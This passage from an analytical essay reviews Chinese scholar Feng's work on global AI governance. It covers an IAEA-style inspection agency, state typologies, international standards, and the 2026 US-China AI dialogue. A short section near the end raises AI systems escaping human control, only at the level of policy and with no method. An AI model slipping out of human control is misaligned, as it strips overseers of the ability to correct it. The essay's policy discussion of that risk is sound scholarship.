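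The report's most ambitious idea comes from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who said in June 2023 that he supported an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that countries do not divert material to weapons. Lu and colleagues thought a binding agency of this kind might become the basic structure of future rules.

In their 2025 article on nuclear comparisons, Su and Jia warn against copying nuclear controls for AI. They think the comparison exaggerates how alike the two technologies are and encourages people to see AI as a new Cold War between two powers, leaving everyone else out. The first objection is more serious for an inspection agency, because uranium is scarce and hard to hide, while a trained AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Inspectors might still be able to monitor the large data centres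 where companies train the most advanced models, so the comparison is much more useful for overseeing training than for controlling a model afterwards.

The UN has so far chosen a milder approach. In 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, which Li Yan describes in the first issue of Fudan's *Global AI Innovative Governance*. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue brings governments together, but neither carries out inspections.

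### Power, security and development

In their 2024 article, Feng, Xue and Ma examine why governments govern AI so differently. They start with what a state can influence. They argue that scientists drive the technology and investors drive the industry, and that both need expertise governments mostly lack, so states influence AI mainly through rules.

Ideally, those rules would keep AI safe while research, industry and military uses all advance. Feng, Xue and Ma doubt that states can manage this for long, because AI develops in sudden leaps while laws must go through consultation, drafting, debate and approval. Rules that come too early hold back research and new industries. If they come too late, companies and armies have already spread the technology without effective limits, and the risks have built up.

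Two of the laws they discuss show how much the delay varies. Seven Chinese agencies issued interim measures on generative AI in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, but it did not enter into force until August 2024. Before then, legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the first draft had not covered. The article treats slowness as a feature of states in general, but a government that can regulate without a parliament can move much faster, though it also hears fewer objections before it acts.

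Since no government can put every goal first, Feng, Xue and Ma classify governments by the goal they rank highest:

| Main goal | Who pursues it | How they govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Power | United States | Executive orders and company self-regulation at home, restrictions on rivals abroad |
| Security | European Union, Britain, India | Regulation first; in the EU, a binding law with four levels of risk |
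| Development | China, Japan, Russia | Flexible rules and principles, usually as part of a national development strategy |

They support this with official documents, including more than 20 from the United States since 2016. Such documents are better evidence of how governments want to be seen than of what they want.

Russia does not fit easily into the article's distinction between development and the pursuit of power. According to the article, Russia concentrates its limited resources on a few fields closely tied to national security and hopes for a military breakthrough. If that counts as development, it is hard to see why American investment in AI research counts as the pursuit of power. Feng knows the Russian case well, and his 2022 article on Russia's AI governance in *俄罗斯学刊* is the work that most directly combines his two subjects.

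The difference seems to be that the United States is already ahead. Feng, Xue and Ma say that it is almost the only country currently able to choose the power path. Its place in that category is therefore better evidence of its lead than of its intentions. The article also leaves open what China would want once it had caught up.

The article says countries soon become locked into a path, yet it also says Britain moved from development to security after Rishi Sunak became prime minister.

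Other Chinese scholars describe a less hostile contest. In the same journal issue, Yan Shaohua and Yang Zhao find no substantial conflict between the European and American models. They attribute the differences to policy traditions, interest groups and the shape of each AI industry, and suggest that China seek a balance between the two models. Qi Haotian (2025), in *超越二元论*, argues that relations between countries depend on how serious a risk is and how easy it is to identify. Giving each country a single label therefore obscures the fact that two countries can compete over one use of AI and cooperate over another.

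Feng, Xue and Ma are more convincing when they say that Europe's strict rules may reduce its influence in the long run, because a region with a weak AI industry will struggle to keep setting standards for others. Daniel Gros of Bocconi University made a similar point at the 2026 Shanghai Forum, describing the EU as leading in regulation but lagging in industry, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. The 2024 article's claim that the AI Act could raise European AI companies' costs by up to 17% is less convincing, because the source it cites is a newspaper column by Feng.

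Feng and his co-authors predict that the competition will get worse. Each government will try to turn its own rules into international ones, and governance will become a means of gaining an advantage instead of a way to make AI safe. They want a fair, agile and efficient global system and call the road to it long and difficult, but they offer no plan for getting there.

### What international organisations can do

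Feng is more hopeful in a 2026 article with Zhang Tianyu. The article came out of a project, funded by the National Social Science Fund, on China's part in global AI governance. Feng and Zhang cover the UN and its agencies, groups of states such as the G7 and G20, and technical bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

They argue that these organisations form a chain in which forums help governments and companies reach a consensus, standards turn the consensus into rules, and training and pilot projects help poorer countries apply them. Each organisation takes the role it is suited to. The G20 has political weight but little technical expertise, so its leaders endorse broad principles and leave the details to others.

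The part about standards is the strongest because it explains how rules can spread without a treaty. In 2023, ISO and its partner, the International Electrotechnical Commission, published a standard for managing AI within an organisation, including identifying risks, assessing a system's impact and checking suppliers. Adoption is voluntary, but companies adopt it because customers trust them more, their products work across borders, and one international standard is cheaper to follow than many national ones. Feng and Zhang name Tesla and Nvidia among the companies that use such standards.

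This only works while following the rules is good for business. A certificate may help a company sell its product, but it gives the company little reason to give up a dangerous product that is profitable. Armies don't sell to customers, so this commercial incentive doesn't apply to them.

Most of the evidence in the article concerns what the organisations have produced. More than 70 countries have committed to the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and a programme in Southeast Asia offers digital training to 5.5 million people. These figures measure activity and are weak evidence that anyone behaves differently. All 193 UNESCO member states endorsed its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which, as Feng and Zhang note, rules out using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. But the recommendation isn't binding, and governments that endorsed it, including China's,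 still use AI to watch people on a large scale.

The article also assumes too readily that international organizations are neutral. It says that nobody sees the World Economic Forum as an advocate for particular companies, although large companies pay for much of the Forum's work. It praises an industrial AI alliance that the UN's industrial development agency founded with Huawei, but doesn't discuss what Huawei gains from it. The alliance may well help factories in poorer countries, but it also introduces them to a Chinese supplier.

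Feng and Zhang describe Western institutions much more favorably here than the 2023 report did. They credit the G7 with the first framework for self-regulation by developers of frontier models, and call the EU a pioneer. Feng may have changed his mind, or the difference may come from his co-authors.

In the conclusion, Feng and Zhang admit that international organisations have weak enforcement powers, that their members want different things, and that developed countries hold most of the resources. These limits are serious and deserved more than a short passage at the end. The organisations can help countries that already want to cooperate, but they have much less to offer when the United States and China are unwilling to do so.

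### Three disruptions

Feng's Shanghai Forum talk in April 2026 focused on that problem. According to the summary of the talk, fast technical change, growing military threats and competition between great powers are disrupting AI governance at the same time. Armed forces have put language models into their command systems and shortened the time between finding a target and striking it. They have also tested drone swarms and robotic dogs in combat. The contest over chips is leading the United States and China to build separate technological systems.

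He concluded that the Chinese, American and European systems of governance were developing in parallel "without substantive convergence", and that progress at the UN was slow. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, he also called on all countries to participate more and to seek a balance between development and governance. This advice is sensible, but it leaves out the hard question of what the United States or China should give up.

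His judgement about the UN is fair relative to the speed of the technology, but creating both a scientific panel and a global dialogue in one year is quick for the UN. The claim about convergence fits binding laws better than technical standards, as his article with Zhang shows. Chinese and American companies can follow the same ISO standard even when their governments agree on very little.

### The US-Chinese dialogue

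A few weeks after the talk, at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. They had held only one round under President Biden, in Geneva in 2024. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials supported the new talks partly because they thought the talks would help Washington learn about China's advances and weaknesses.

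The two sides made progress in September, when they discussed AI during trade consultations, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. Later that week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, they agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the dialogue had begun.

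So far this supports Feng more than it contradicts him. Six months after the summit, the two governments had announced talks and a channel, but no common rules. A quarrel over tariffs or chips could also interrupt the talks, which grew partly out of trade negotiations.

The incident channel could still matter a great deal. Feng's work on strategy suggests that machines may escalate a crisis before people understand what is happening. If an AI system attacks a foreign network by mistake, its government can use the channel to tell the other side at once that the attack was unintended. The other side may not believe this, but without the message it would have to guess whether the attack was deliberate.

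The dialogue also shows that governments can cooperate on one danger without bringing their systems closer together. In a later session of the forum where Feng spoke, Zhao Minghao of Fudan University proposed a "modular" approach, in which China and the United States would work together on particular problems, such as cybercrime, while competing elsewhere. Zhao's approach describes what happened in the following months better than Feng's picture of parallel systems does.

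### Misuse, war and loss of control

Feng writes mainly about misuse, war and rivalry. The military threats he describes in his 2026 talk come from weapons that people choose to build and use. In their article, he and Zhang mention "value alignment", the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, only when describing an engineering association's programmes.

Feng comes closest to discussing the possibility of AI escaping human control at the end of the 2024 article, where he, Xue and Ma warn that existing governance would struggle to cope if the relationship between people and AI changed greatly in a short time. They do not describe such a change or how to prepare for it. They then say that competition over governance could do serious harm even without such a change.

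This gap matters because the two kinds of danger call for different rules. A ban on certain weapons restrains the people who use AI. To keep control of a very capable system, governments would also have to regulate its developers, for instance by requiring tests before release.

It also makes cooperation harder to explain. A country may gain from its own weapons even if it fears its rival's, but neither side gains from an AI system that nobody controls. In the same Fudan issue as Feng and Zhang, Lang Ping and Zhang Mengxi give preventing loss of control as one reason for China and Western countries to keep some safety dialogue going.

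### How close Feng is to official Chinese positions

Feng's policy positions are very close to his government's. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 gives equal weight to development and security, and calls for respect for sovereignty and a fairer system of governance. The texts Feng signed also favour a central role for the UN and more influence for developing countries. The 2024 article praises the initiative warmly and describes Chinese policy only in favourable terms, while calling American policy a source of harmful competition.

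In November 2023 China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, published a list of AI risks, which included data theft, cyberattacks and threats to the economy and the armed forces. The ministry proposed better laws and regulations as one remedy, according to Akin Gump's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Feng and Lu's work on national security similarly calls for governance systems and stronger regulators.

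Feng departs from the official line mostly in how he explains events. Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan (2025), in *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践*, present China's approach as a sound plan for the whole world, based on common and cooperative security. Feng's 2024 article instead concludes, without exempting China, that states put their own interests first and try to make their own rules international. In the 2026 talk, he treats China's system as one of three that are failing to converge.

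The 2023 report may contain a larger disagreement that it does not present as one. A binding agency modelled on the IAEA would have to inspect Chinese laboratories as well as American ones, which would be hard to reconcile with China's insistence on sovereignty.
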